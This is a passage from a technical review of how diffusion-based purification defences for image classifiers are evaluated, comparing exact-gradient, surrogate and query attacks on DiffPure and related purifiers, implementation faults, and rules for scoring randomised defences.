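This gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation, apart from rounding. Du and colleagues compared the two and found differences of about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷.

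Du and colleagues describe the memory requirement as constant, whatever the number of steps. This is true of the graphics card's memory, which holds the internal results of only one step at a time. The saved images and noise take more space with each added step, but the method keeps them in the computer's main memory, where they take up little space. At four bytes per value, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 KB, so 100 steps need about 2.5 MB for images and noise together.

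Checkpointing is slower than ordinary backpropagation because it runs every denoising step forward twice. Du and colleagues found that it took about twice as long in cases where ordinary backpropagation fitted into memory. On the same hardware, attacking one image defended by DiffPure took them 18 minutes with checkpointing, 23 minutes with the adjoint method and 4 minutes with a surrogate. Larger batches might speed up the adjoint method somewhat, but in this test it was slower and far less accurate than checkpointing, which gives exact gradients.

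### How many attack draws?

An exact gradient through one run of a random purifier is exact only for the noise drawn in that run. The attacker wants a change that works under fresh noise, so expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over H runs:

ĝ = (1/H) · Σ ∇L( f(T_h(x)), y ), summed over runs h = 1 to H

where T_h is the purifier with the noise of run h. (Du and colleagues average the classifier's scores before computing the loss, which serves the same purpose.) The number H is the number of attack draws.

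Suppose the gradient for one colour value has mean μ over many runs and standard deviation σ between runs. The average over H runs has a standard deviation of σ/√H. If the errors are roughly normal, the attack gets the sign right with probability Φ(√H · r), where r is the size of μ divided by σ. For two illustrative values of r:

| Attack draws H | Signs right if r = 0.1 | Signs right if r = 0.3 |
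|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 62% |
| 10 | 62% | 83% |
| 20 | 67% | 91% |
| 40 | 74% | 97% |
| 128 | 87% | over 99.9% |

With too few draws, many of the attack's steps cancel one another, and it stalls at a lower loss than it could reach, as SPSA does with too few directions. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

*ADBM*, which proposes a purifier trained to remove adversarial changes, also tests DiffPure using checkpointed gradients. Robust accuracy was 45.83% with 200 PGD steps and 20 attack draws, 45.64% with twice the draws, and 46.16% with twice the steps. Robust accuracy varied by more than a percentage point between repeats of the attack, so neither change made a detectable difference. Twenty draws were apparently enough for this defence, though another could need more.

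An earlier attack by Chen and colleagues also used checkpointing but left DiffPure with 53.52%. *ADBM* attributes the higher figure to that attack using too few steps or draws. This is plausible, but the two tests do not separate the effect of steps from that of draws.

### What the computation costs

The attack in *ADBM* makes 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 calls to the denoising network for each image, not counting the backward pass and the repeated steps. Lee and Kim estimated that a test with only 30 calls per purification would take almost ten days on one A100, a large data-centre card. Du and colleagues used half as many PGD steps and still needed nine days for a full test of DiffPure on 510 images, using a workstation with three smaller cards.

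A defence can impose this cost without becoming any more robust. *ADBM* also tested DiffPure with a deterministic reverse process called DDIM, which works with few steps:

| DDIM steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.50% | 41.21% |
| 10 | 92.18% | 41.02% |
| 5 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 1 | 91.80% | 41.41% |

Against attacks using full gradients, the purifier was as robust with one step as with a hundred. Using a hundred steps made the test take a hundred times as much compute and would have made an approximate gradient less reliable.

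Nie and colleagues found that a random reverse process was 31 points more robust than a deterministic one. In these results, with full gradients taken through both, the random process with 100 steps kept 45.83% accuracy and the deterministic one 41.21%. Most of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from a weak attack.

### DiffPure under later tests

In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu built their own tool for computing exact gradients through purifiers. Using AutoAttack with just ten steps, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with the 62.11% that Liu, Liu and colleagues had reported.

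The table sets this result beside others at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. So far as the papers make clear, one run of the defence decided whether each finished adversarial example had succeeded. (WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 are a smaller and a larger WideResNet.)

| Test | Classifier | Gradient | Attack and steps | Attack draws | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 100 | 20 | 70.64% |
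| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | Adjoint | PGD, 200 | 20 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 | 20 | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-70-16 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 | 20 | 51.13% |
| *ADBM* | probably WRN-70-16 | Full | PGD, 200 | 20 | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | not given in the main text | Full | AutoAttack, 10 | not given in the main text | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Full | APGD, 100 | 20 | 45.69% |
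| Du and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Full | PGD, 100 | 20 | 43.53% |

Lee and Kim's first two results are directly comparable because they differ only in the gradient used. Du and colleagues' two results differ mainly in the attack algorithm.

*ADBM* compares the 45.83% it reports with 51.13%, Lee and Kim's result for the larger classifier, which suggests that it used that classifier too. If so, full gradients lowered accuracy by a further 5 points, rather than the one point implied by a comparison with Lee and Kim's 46.84% for the smaller classifier.

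Du and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran the surrogate attack on their own 510 images. Accuracy was 50.39% under that attack and 43.53% under PGD with full gradients. Clean accuracy was also different, at 80.00% in the surrogate test and 88.82% in the PGD test, so the shortened purifier seems to have been used to evaluate the images as well as to supply the gradients, which makes the exact size of the gap uncertain.

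It is less clear how *ADBM* judged its finished examples. Its main text gives results over three repeats of the attack but no number of evaluation draws. Judging by its clean accuracy, it probably used a single run. When Du and colleagues averaged the scores from 50 runs, DiffPure's clean accuracy rose from 89.00% to 93.33%. *ADBM* reports 90.49%, almost the same as the 90.43% that Lee and Kim got from a single run with the larger classifier.

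Kassis and colleagues' result is harder to compare with the others because the classifier and the number of draws are uncertain. They also used only 256 images, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so 48.05% is compatible with either of the results near 46%. Still, the attack was far stronger with ten steps using their gradients than with 200 steps using adjoint gradients. Du and colleagues saw the loss level off after about 20 steps on an example image. Both findings suggest that extra steps add little once the gradient is accurate.

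The same pattern holds for GDMP. Its accuracy was 24.06% with Lee and Kim's surrogate, 22.07% in *ADBM* and 19.53% in Kassis and colleagues' ten-step test. These three tests used different settings, but all gave figures far below the 75.59% measured with BPDA. The accuracy of either defence falls much further if the attack counts as successful when any one of several runs produces an error.

### Faults in programs that claim exact gradients

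Checkpointing gives exact gradients in theory, but an implementation can still compute them incorrectly. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier implementations and found several faults that could make a purifier look more robust than it is.

A denoising network receives the current time t along with the image, because the amount of noise to remove depends on t. A widely used solver library converts the time values to another number format internally, which rounds them. If the checkpointing code doesn't make the same conversion, the network receives slightly different times in the forward pass and the recomputation, and the computed gradient is that of a slightly different purifier.

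When a program recomputes the purifier's steps to obtain gradients, it should reuse the noise from the forward pass, but some programs draw new noise. This matters little for an ordinary diffusion purifier. Each step has the form D_k(u_k, z_k) = m(u_k) + σ_k · z_k, so the noise term disappears when the attacker differentiates with respect to u_k. In a guided purifier, the guidance may depend on the noise, so drawing new noise can bias the gradient.

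Missing guidance gradients are a more serious problem. GDMP uses the attacker's image at the start of purification and again at every step, when it pulls the result back towards that image. The full gradient therefore has an extra term:

∂L/∂x = √α(t*) · g_K + Σ_k (∂D_k/∂x)ᵀ · g_{k−1}

where ∂D_k/∂x is the direct effect of the attacker's image on step k through the guidance. Basic checkpointing computes only the first term. The guidance is itself usually a gradient, so the second term needs second derivatives, which standard software does not keep unless the programmer asks for them.

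The purifier MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the first term disappears and only the second remains. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy with WRN-28-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78%, even when the system's answer was the most common label among 128 runs.

Standard attack code, including AutoAttack's, runs the draws one after another, so using many of them is impractically slow. Kassis and colleagues process them in parallel and have used up to 128. They also found that DiffHammer, a recent attack on purifiers, in effect used a surrogate in place of full gradients and implemented that surrogate differently from the way Lee and Kim did.

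A tester can catch many such faults by shortening the purifier until ordinary backpropagation fits into memory, then comparing the two gradients under the same noise. This comparison misses a guidance term that both programs omit. The tester can detect that omission by changing the image slightly, rerunning the purifier with the same noise, and checking whether the loss changes as the gradient predicts.

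### When the exact gradient is useless

Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier based on an energy function, a network U that assigns low values to natural-looking images. Hill, one of the three researchers, had helped to design it several years earlier. It takes 1,500 noisy steps downhill:

u_new = u − (η²/2) · ∇U(u) + η · z

where η sets the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. Its designers had measured 54.90% robust accuracy under BPDA. With full gradients, Du and colleagues measured 6.08%.

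These two figures belong to different versions of the network. Differentiating one step gives

J = I − (η²/2) · ∇²U(u)

where I is the identity, which passes a gradient through unchanged, and ∇²U is the table of second derivatives of U. The original network used leaky ReLU activations, whose graph consists of two straight lines. The second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, so J = I. The exact gradient through all 1,500 steps is then the same as BPDA's, and contains no information about how the purifier responds to the attack.

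Du and colleagues therefore trained a new version with a smooth activation. It kept 49.80% accuracy under BPDA and 6.08% under full gradients, with the scores averaged over 50 runs in both cases. This is the fair comparison, and the difference is still large, at nearly 44 points.

The original version kept 53.5% accuracy when retested with BPDA. Its gradients are clearly masked, so this result does not show that sharp activations make the purifier safer. An attacker could run the original purifier in the forward pass and substitute the smooth activation only in the backward pass, a form of BPDA that uses more knowledge of the purifier.

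### PGD or AutoAttack?

Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for diffusion purifiers. Du and colleagues' results suggest that the choice hardly matters if the gradients are exact. They used APGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack's version for random defences. All these results are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Test | Defence | Gradient | PGD | AutoAttack or APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
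| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | Surrogate | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | ADP | Full | 33.48% | 59.53% |
| Du and colleagues | DiffPure | Full | 43.53% | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | DDPM purifier | Full | 41.56% | 40.20% |
| Du and colleagues | Smooth energy-based purifier | Full | 8.43% | 7.84% |

(The DDPM purifier also uses a diffusion model, but one trained with a fixed sequence of noise levels.)

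Inexact gradients cannot fully explain the disagreement over whether PGD or AutoAttack is stronger, because Lee and Kim's largest gap, 26 points, was for ADP, where their gradients were exact. *ADBM* also used full gradients and also found PGD stronger. However, Kassis and colleagues got one of the stronger results against DiffPure from AutoAttack with only ten steps.

The amount of computation doesn't explain it either, because Lee and Kim's PGD used 4,000 gradients per image, the same number as the random version of AutoAttack. Each AutoAttack run was shorter, but Du and colleagues' PGD needed only 100 steps to do at least as much damage.

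Noise may partly explain PGD's advantage over APGD. With a random purifier, the loss may fall after a good step because of an unlucky draw, and APGD may then halve its step size too early. APGD also returns to the image with the highest loss so far, which may have ranked highest only because of a lucky draw. Ordinary PGD neither adapts its step size nor returns to earlier images. Lee and Kim found that PGD's advantage grew as the purifier added more noise, which fits this explanation.

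The attacks may also have returned different kinds of image. In an example from Du and colleagues, the first image to fool the purifier had a much lower loss than later ones. Such an image may have succeeded by chance, and fresh noise can easily restore the correct label. Du and colleagues therefore evaluated the misclassified image with the highest loss for APGD and the last image for PGD. If Lee and Kim's AutoAttack returned weaker images, this could explain much of the gap, but nobody seems to have tested this by changing only which image the attack returns.

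In Lee and Kim's tests, PGD and AutoAttack gave much closer results under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. DiffPure kept 79.45% accuracy under PGD and 81.70% under AutoAttack, while ADP kept 73.32% and 79.57%. PGD was still stronger against both defences, so their recommendation is sound for the implementations they used. The tests are weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves, since AutoAttack's results on purifiers seem to depend heavily on how an implementation handles random draws and selects the final image.

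## What can SPSA and Square show about a randomised purifier?

SPSA and the Square attack can reveal when misleading gradients have made a white-box attack fail. If both also fail, the tester learns much less, because they depend on the model's scores, which a purifier's random noise disturbs.

### ADP with and without noise

Yoon and colleagues tested two versions of ADP on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One version added Gaussian noise to the image before purifying it, and the other did not. Lee and Kim later attacked the noisy version with exact gradients:

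| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 90.60% | 86.14% |
| BPDA (with EOT over 15 runs for the noisy version) | 76.87% | 70.01% |
| SPSA | 47.6% | 80.80% |
| PGD with full gradients and EOT | not tested | 33.48% |

A white-box attacker can also submit images and read the scores, so the best white-box attack must lower accuracy at least as much as SPSA does. On the version without noise, accuracy was 29 points higher under BPDA than under SPSA. BPDA therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 29 points.

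Yoon and colleagues added the noise to fix this weakness, and accuracy under SPSA rose to 80.80%. They also ran PGD on the classifier alone, as an attacker who did not know about the purifier would, and accuracy was 80.24% in one table and 83.93% in another. SPSA queried the complete system but did about as little damage as this attack, so the rise to 80.80% may not mean that the noise fixed the weakness.

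The full-gradient result shows that SPSA had overestimated the noisy version's robustness by at least 47 points, so ADP's accuracy under SPSA did not show that it was robust. Differences in the sample cannot account for much of the gap, because Lee and Kim used 512 images and measured almost the same clean accuracy, 85.66%.

SPSA's settings were workable, since the attack had cut the noiseless version's accuracy by 43 points. Noise is the most likely reason it later failed against the noisy version, though the two versions also differed in other ways. The noiseless version used hand-tuned step sizes, because the adaptive ones worked badly without noise, and the noisy version averaged its answer over ten runs.

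It is also unclear whether the noise made ADP more robust. The figures of 47.6% without noise and 33.48% with it are both upper estimates, and they come from different attacks.

### How noise weakens SPSA

A random purifier gives a different loss each time it processes the same image. Let τ be the standard deviation of that loss. If each query draws its own noise, the difference between SPSA's two losses, at x + δv and x − δv, has a noise variance of 2τ². After the division by 2δ, each single-direction estimate contains noise with variance

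2τ² / (2δ)² = τ² / (2δ²).

Halving δ quadruples this variance, so on a random system a small δ gives an estimate that is mostly noise.

Even without noise, each estimate already contains interference from the other colour values, with a variance of about ‖g‖² for a linear loss with gradient g. The defence's noise therefore has the same effect as dividing the number of directions by

1 + τ² / (2δ²‖g‖²).

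For example, suppose that the best perturbation within 8/255 would raise the loss by 5, that all 3,072 colour values contribute equally, and that τ is 0.5. With 128 directions per iteration, SPSA would perform as follows:

| Trial size δ | Typical real difference between the two losses | Typical noise in that difference | Equivalent noise-free directions | Signs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.7 | 0.008 | 50.1% |
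| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 51 | 55% |

Without noise, the attack would get 58% of the signs right at any of these trial sizes. A δ of 0.1 is three times the budget, so the slope between the two trial images may poorly predict how small changes affect the loss. But the purifier's noise also smooths the average loss over short distances, so a larger δ may suit a random purifier better than an ordinary classifier.

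An attacker can make up for the noise with more queries. At δ = 0.01, matching 128 noise-free directions takes about 19,500 noisy ones, or 39,000 queries per iteration instead of 256. Repeating each query and averaging the results would also reduce the noise, but using the same queries for new directions is better because it reduces the interference too.

A tester who controls the defence can reduce the noise with much less computation by running both trial images with the same random numbers. Most of the noise then cancels in the subtraction, and if the purifier is smooth, the remaining variance no longer grows as δ shrinks. An outside attacker cannot do this, so the test is no longer black-box. It is still legitimate for estimating the worst case, because a white-box attacker can choose the random numbers in their own copy of the defence.

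Noise also weakens gradient attacks, but less severely. When Yoon and colleagues varied the number of runs that BPDA averaged at each step, ADP's accuracy was 76.46% with one run, 70.01% with 15 and 67.60% with 50. Backpropagation doesn't divide the noise by a small δ, and each run gives a slope for all 3,072 colour values, whereas a pair of SPSA queries gives one number. This is why Lee and Kim could lower ADP's accuracy so much more with 4,000 gradients per image.

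### How noise weakens Square

Square compares the correct label's lead on each new image with the lowest lead measured so far. That lowest measurement is the kept image's true lead if the system is deterministic, but on a random system it may be low only by chance. Square doesn't measure the kept image again, so it accepts a later patch only if the measured lead is even lower.

Suppose the noise in the lead is normally distributed and the attack has tried many equally good candidates. The next table gives the typical luckiest reading, and the chance that the attack accepts one more patch. The useful patch lowers the true lead by half a standard deviation of the noise:

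| Candidates so far | Luckiest reading, in standard deviations below the mean | Chance of accepting a useless patch | Chance of accepting a useful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 6% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 3.7 | 0.01% | 0.07% |

At the start, the attack makes the opposite mistake and accepts bad patches. When it has only one earlier reading to beat, it accepts half of the patches that have no effect and 36% of those that raise the lead by half a standard deviation. It may therefore keep several bad patches early on and then reject nearly all the good ones.

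Square also stops at the first error. If a purifier mislabels an unaltered image in 1% of runs, Square will hit an error after about 100 queries on average, even if its patches do nothing. It then returns an image that the purifier will almost certainly label correctly on the next run.

Averaging m readings of each candidate divides the noise by √m. Croce and Hein's modified Square averages 20 readings per candidate over 1,000 iterations. This raises the chance of accepting the useful patch by the end of the run from 0.3% to about 16%, but it also raises the number of queries from 1,000 to 20,000.

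Smaller improvements take far more readings to detect. The attacker needs about 540 readings with a patch and as many without it to tell correctly 95% of the time whether the patch has lowered the lead by a tenth of a standard deviation. Twenty readings can therefore be far too few, which may be why the modified Square had so little effect in Croce and Hein's tests.

Purifiers make these extra queries slow. Lee and Kim's defence takes 470 denoising steps to purify an image and combines ten such runs into one answer, so a single query takes 4,700 calls to the denoising network and 20,000 queries take 94 million. But if the system averages its scores over ten runs before replying, the noise in each reply is about a third of what a single run would give, and the attacker has less averaging left to do.

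### Query attacks on later purifiers

Several later purifiers have kept nearly all their accuracy under query attacks. The table compares those results with white-box ones, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and RayS is a search attack that needs only the predicted label. ScoreOpt purifies an image by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce a diffusion model's denoising error.

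| Purifier and dataset | Clean accuracy | Query attack | Accuracy under query attack | Accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purify++, CIFAR-10 | 92.41% | Square, default settings | 91.21% | 83.33% (BPDA with EOT) |
| Purify++, CIFAR-10 | 92.41% | SPSA, 100 iterations of 128 samples | 90.5% | 83.33% (BPDA with EOT) |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, CIFAR-10 | 90.16% | Square, budget not given | 89.38% | 55.82% (PGD, surrogate gradients) |
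| ScoreOpt, CIFAR-10 | 91% to 95%, depending on version | SPSA, "1,280 queries" | 91.80% | 67.68% (PGD, surrogate gradients) |
| DiffPure, SVHN | 93.93% | Square, 5,000 steps | 92.15% | 34.30% (PGD, surrogate gradients) |
| ADBM's purifier, SVHN | 93.49% | Square, 5,000 steps | 93.32% | 47.7% (PGD, on CIFAR-10) |

The white-box figures for DiffPure and ADBM's purifier come from separate tests with different settings or data, so the exact sizes of the gaps mean little. But each gap is more than 45 points, far too large for those differences to explain.

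RayS and SPSA did as little damage as Square on SVHN. DiffPure kept 92.97% accuracy under RayS and 92.19% under SPSA, while ADBM's purifier kept 93.16% and 93.49%. ADBM's clean accuracy was also 93.49%, so SPSA had no measurable effect on it. SPSA used 40 iterations of 128 samples, or 10,240 queries if each sample used a pair of queries, and a δ of only 0.001. For the same noise in the loss, the noise variance of the gradient estimate is 100 times as large with this δ as with 0.01. The same settings cut an undefended network's accuracy from 98.11% to 13.48%, so the attack worked well without noise.

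ScoreOpt's white-box figure was itself much too high. A later test with 200 PGD steps and 20 attack draws reduced its accuracy to 13.28%. That test used a larger WideResNet classifier, but this would hardly explain such a large drop. The SPSA result was therefore nearly 80 points above the accuracy under the stronger attack.

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their SPSA and Square results that gradient obfuscation did not affect Purify++. The results don't support this, because noise can defeat both query attacks even if the gradients are badly misleading. Their BPDA test doesn't rule out obfuscation either, since BPDA greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness and they did not attack Purify++ with full gradients.

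Their settings also help explain the "1,280 queries" they took from the ADP tests. With 128 samples per iteration and 100 iterations, the attack used about 25,600 queries per image if each sample was a pair of queries, and 12,800 if it was not. In the list of settings, 1,280 appears only as the maximum batch size, which normally controls how many images a program processes at once and does not affect the attack's strength. If Yoon and colleagues meant the same setting by "batch size", their 1,280 does not measure how hard SPSA attacked ADP.

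A query attack that barely works is also a poor way to rank defences. Zhang and colleagues compare Purify++'s 91.21% accuracy under Square with DiffPure's 85.42%, a difference of nearly 6 points. But Purify++'s clean accuracy is also more than 3 points higher, so over half of its apparent advantage may have nothing to do with the attack. The samples probably differed too, since Purify++'s clean accuracy in the paper's BPDA test on 512 images was 89.91%, lower than its accuracy under Square.

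### When the attacker can only query

Defenders can fairly reply that many real attackers have no access to gradients. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep the weights secret, limit queries and block accounts that submit thousands of nearly identical pictures. For such a company, a test with a realistic query limit may be more informative than a white-box test, and the noise that obstructs SPSA and Square is a practical benefit.

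The threat model can reverse which defence looks best. On SVHN, the strongest of three adversarially trained networks kept 67.23% accuracy under Square, 75.16% under RayS and 80.39% under SPSA, while DiffPure kept about 92% under all three. In the white-box tests by Lee and Kim, three adversarially trained networks kept between 52.83% and 60.90% under AutoAttack, while DiffPure kept 34.30% under PGD. The two comparisons did not use all the same networks, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

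It can also change how a developer should set up a purifier. Yoon and colleagues tested ADP with several noise levels:

| Standard deviation of added noise | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 66.94% | 6.08% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 87.13% | 41.06% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 83.93% | 70.01% |

If the attacker doesn't know about the purifier, a noise level of 0.10 is clearly better than 0.25, since it gives higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images. But if the attacker does know and uses BPDA, accuracy is 29 points lower at 0.10 than at 0.25.

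An attacker who cannot see inside the system may still be able to build a copy of it. Lee and Kim used publicly available classifiers and diffusion models for their CIFAR-10 tests, as many researchers do. If a company did the same, an attacker could download the parts, run a white-box attack on their own computer and submit only the finished image. That takes one query, so a limit of 5,000 queries would not prevent it.

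The copy doesn't have to be exact. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim took gradients from one denoising procedure to attack purifiers that used another. The two procedures were the random DDPM and the deterministic DDIM. Robust accuracy was only 1.7 to 3.4 points higher than with gradients from the right procedure, and never above 54%. However, the copies used the same diffusion model and classifier as the defences, and an attacker who had to train their own would presumably do worse.

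The transfer attacks in most papers on purifiers don't test this threat, because the attacker has only the classifier, not a copy of the purifier. Purify++ kept about 91% accuracy under such an attack, but that is little evidence of how it would do against an attacker who downloads a similar diffusion model.

A claim of robustness to query attacks therefore needs to state:

- **The number of queries per image.** This should include both queries in each SPSA pair, as well as any repeats and restarts.
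- **What the system returns.** It may give all the scores or only the winning label, and it may average several runs before replying.
- **How the system draws its noise.** If it draws new noise for every query, an attacker can average repeated queries. If it always uses the same noise for the same image, repeats return the same answer, and the attacker has to average over slightly different images instead.
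- **What else the attacker has.** A public diffusion model, a public classifier or the training data may be enough to build a useful copy.
- **How the attack handled noise.** For SPSA, this means the trial size and the number of directions. For Square, it means the number of readings per patch and whether the attack ever measures the kept image again.

DiffPure kept 92.15% accuracy on SVHN against Square with 5,000 steps and an attacker who had no copy of the purifier. This is an upper estimate of its accuracy under this threat model, because a query attack designed for noisy scores might break more images with the same number of queries.

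## Which answer should count when a defence answers at random?

A random purifier may label an adversarial image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so the tester needs a rule for deciding whether the attack has succeeded. The choice of rule can affect the result as much as the choice of attack. When Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure with ten runs per check, its robust accuracy was 17.19% under one rule and 39.45% under another.

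### Four rules

Suppose an attack has finished, and the defended system mislabels the resulting image in a share p of its runs. The tester submits the image N times, with fresh noise each time. These N runs are the evaluation draws, which are separate from the attack draws behind each gradient. The table shows four ways to score the answers, with the chance of an error if p is 10% and N is 10:

| Rule | What the image adds to the number of robust images | Chance of an error |
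|---|---|---|
| One draw | 1 if a single answer is right | 10% |
| Average over draws | The share of the N answers that are right | 10% per answer |
| Worst-of-N | 1 if all N answers are right | 65% |
| Majority vote | 1 if the most common answer is right | about 0.015% |

The 65% is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. For majority vote, the table gives the chance of at least six errors in ten draws:

Σ C(10, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 10, ≈ 0.00015

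where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of ten. The correct label can still win after six errors if the wrong answers disagree, for example with four votes for "ship", three for "car" and three for "truck". A test with an even number of draws also needs a rule for ties. In this example, exactly five errors are about ten times as likely as six or more.

Some testers average the classifier's scores over the draws and take the label with the highest average, as Du and colleagues do. This usually agrees with a majority vote. But if the correct label leads by 1 in two draws and trails by 5 in a third, it wins the vote despite having a lower average score.

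The rules can disagree completely about which of two defences is better. Suppose defence A mislabels every attacked image in 30% of runs, while defence B always mislabels 30% of the images and never the rest:

| Defence | One draw or average | Worst-of-10 | Majority vote of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 3% | 95% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

### Matching the rule to the use

One draw per image represents an attacker who gets a single attempt. It gives a poor estimate of any particular image's error rate, because the result is always 0 or 1. If the true rate, p, is 30%, the standard deviation of the estimate is 46 percentage points with one draw and 6.5 with the average of fifty.

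Kassis and colleagues call one-draw tests statistically invalid, which seems too strong. If the draw played no part in choosing the image, its result is an unbiased estimate of 1 − p, and averaging over several hundred images removes much of the noise. They also reject the average, arguing that a few fragile images can dominate it. The average cannot distinguish defence A from defence B, but it is still the right measure for an attacker with one attempt.

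Worst-of-N suits an attacker who can try again. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that testing a diffusion purifier on a single random draw underestimates the risk from repeated attempts. Their example, which draws on earlier work, is an attacker trying to log in, who needs only one success and can resubmit the same image until the random noise lets it through.

The number of attempts an attacker gets is part of the threat model. A login system may block the account after about ten failures, but Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts. With unlimited attempts, any image that has some chance of fooling the defence eventually succeeds. If that chance is 1% per attempt, the attacker has an even chance of success within 69 attempts.

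A tester cannot work out the risk from ten submissions by running the system once. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving M submissions requires at least M draws. With p = 10%, a single draw is correct 90% of the time. A tester who assumes every resubmission would give the same result will, on average, put the image's chance of surviving ten submissions at 90%, when the true chance is 35%.

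With more than M draws, the best unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of M draws that contain no error:

C(N − e, M) / C(N, M)

where e is the number of errors in N draws. Two errors in 20 draws give an estimate of 23.7% for surviving ten submissions. A tester who records e for every image can therefore calculate worst-of-M accuracy for any M up to N without repeating the attack.

In Wang and colleagues' own tests at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 46.3% of the images fooled DiffPure in some runs but not others. They say that one draw overestimated its robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 points. They report the underlying figures, 41.7% for one draw and 59.6% for ten, as robust accuracies. These are presumably attack success rates, because worst-of-N accuracy cannot be higher on average with ten draws than with one.

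Majority vote suits a defender who can run the defence several times per answer. On one A100 graphics card, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.29 seconds to purify a CIFAR-10 image once, 6.54 seconds for ten parallel runs and 26.53 seconds for 128. Ten runs therefore add little delay if the card has spare capacity, but on a busy service they would displace other work.

An attacker can resubmit an input to a voting defence too, so a majority vote does not remove that risk. If p, the chance of error on a single run, is 40%, a ten-run vote has six or more errors 17% of the time, and an attacker who requests ten such votes gets at least one with six or more errors 84% of the time. A claim about a voting defence should therefore state how many runs each vote uses and how many votes the attacker may request.

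### DiffBreak's results

Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure and the guided purifier GDMP on 256 CIFAR-10 images. They used AutoAttack with exact gradients, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, up to 100 steps and the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier:

| Defence | Evaluation draws per check | Worst-of-N | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% |
| DiffPure | 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
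| DiffPure | 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% |
| GDMP | 1 | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| GDMP | 10 | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| GDMP | 128 | 5.47% | 32.81% |

Voting with 128 draws did much better than voting with ten, even though the attack was also stronger, averaging 128 draws per gradient instead of the ten used in the other tests.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and eight evaluation draws, DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 classifier had a robust accuracy of 12.11% under worst-of-N and 29.69% under majority vote.

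The attack behind the worst-of-N figures checked the image at every step and stopped at the first success, so with ten draws per check it could run the defence up to 1,000 times on a single image. The figures therefore don't measure how often ten submissions of a finished image would produce an error. If an image had a 1% chance of an error on each run throughout the attack, ten submissions of the finished image would produce at least one error 9.6% of the time, while 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce one.

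Under BPDA, a weak attack, DiffPure kept over 80% accuracy when testers apparently judged each finished image once, but only 32.81% in DiffBreak's worst-of-ten test. That is lower than the accuracy other teams measured under full-gradient attacks judged with one draw. Under majority vote, DiffPure kept 72.27% against BPDA.

Repeated checks can distort a majority vote too. If an image fools the system in 30% of runs, a vote of ten runs has a 4.7% chance of six or more errors, but the chance that this happens in at least one of a hundred votes is 99%. With 128 runs per vote, a hundred votes would almost never produce a wrong majority. Some of DiffPure's rise from 39.45% to 47.72% may therefore come from removing attacks that succeeded by chance, in addition to the real benefit of voting with more runs.

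Kassis and colleagues also ran a test that judged only the final image. Following a protocol by Liu, Liu and colleagues, they submitted that image 20 times and counted any error as a success for the attack. With 20 attack steps and ten attack draws, DiffPure kept 30.86% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 and 35.16% with WideResNet-70-16. The second figure is about twice the 17.19% from the step-by-step test on the same classifier, even though the final image was judged on more draws. The step-by-step attack also had five times as many steps, but the loss in such attacks often levels off after about 20, so the repeated checks probably explain much of the difference.

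In the test with 128 draws, 45 of the 256 images survived the whole attack under worst-of-N, so luck does not explain the whole result. The system could have processed each of those 45 images 12,800 times without an error.

### The attack should aim at the rule

A worst-of-N attack needs to fool the system in only one of N runs, while a majority-vote attack has to fool it in most of them. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging the gradient over the attack draws can be a mistake. Suppose half of a purifier's runs fail if a pixel becomes brighter, and the other half fail if it becomes darker. The two gradients cancel, so the averaged attack makes no progress. An attack that brightens the pixel makes half of the runs fail. It would almost always succeed under worst-of-10, but would get six or more errors in a ten-run vote only 38% of the time.

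Their attack, also called DiffHammer, gives more weight to runs that a single perturbation can fool together. Kassis and colleagues reran it with their own gradients:

| Defence | Attack | Worst-of-10 | Majority vote of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Ordinary averaging | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Ordinary averaging | 7.03% | 16.8% |
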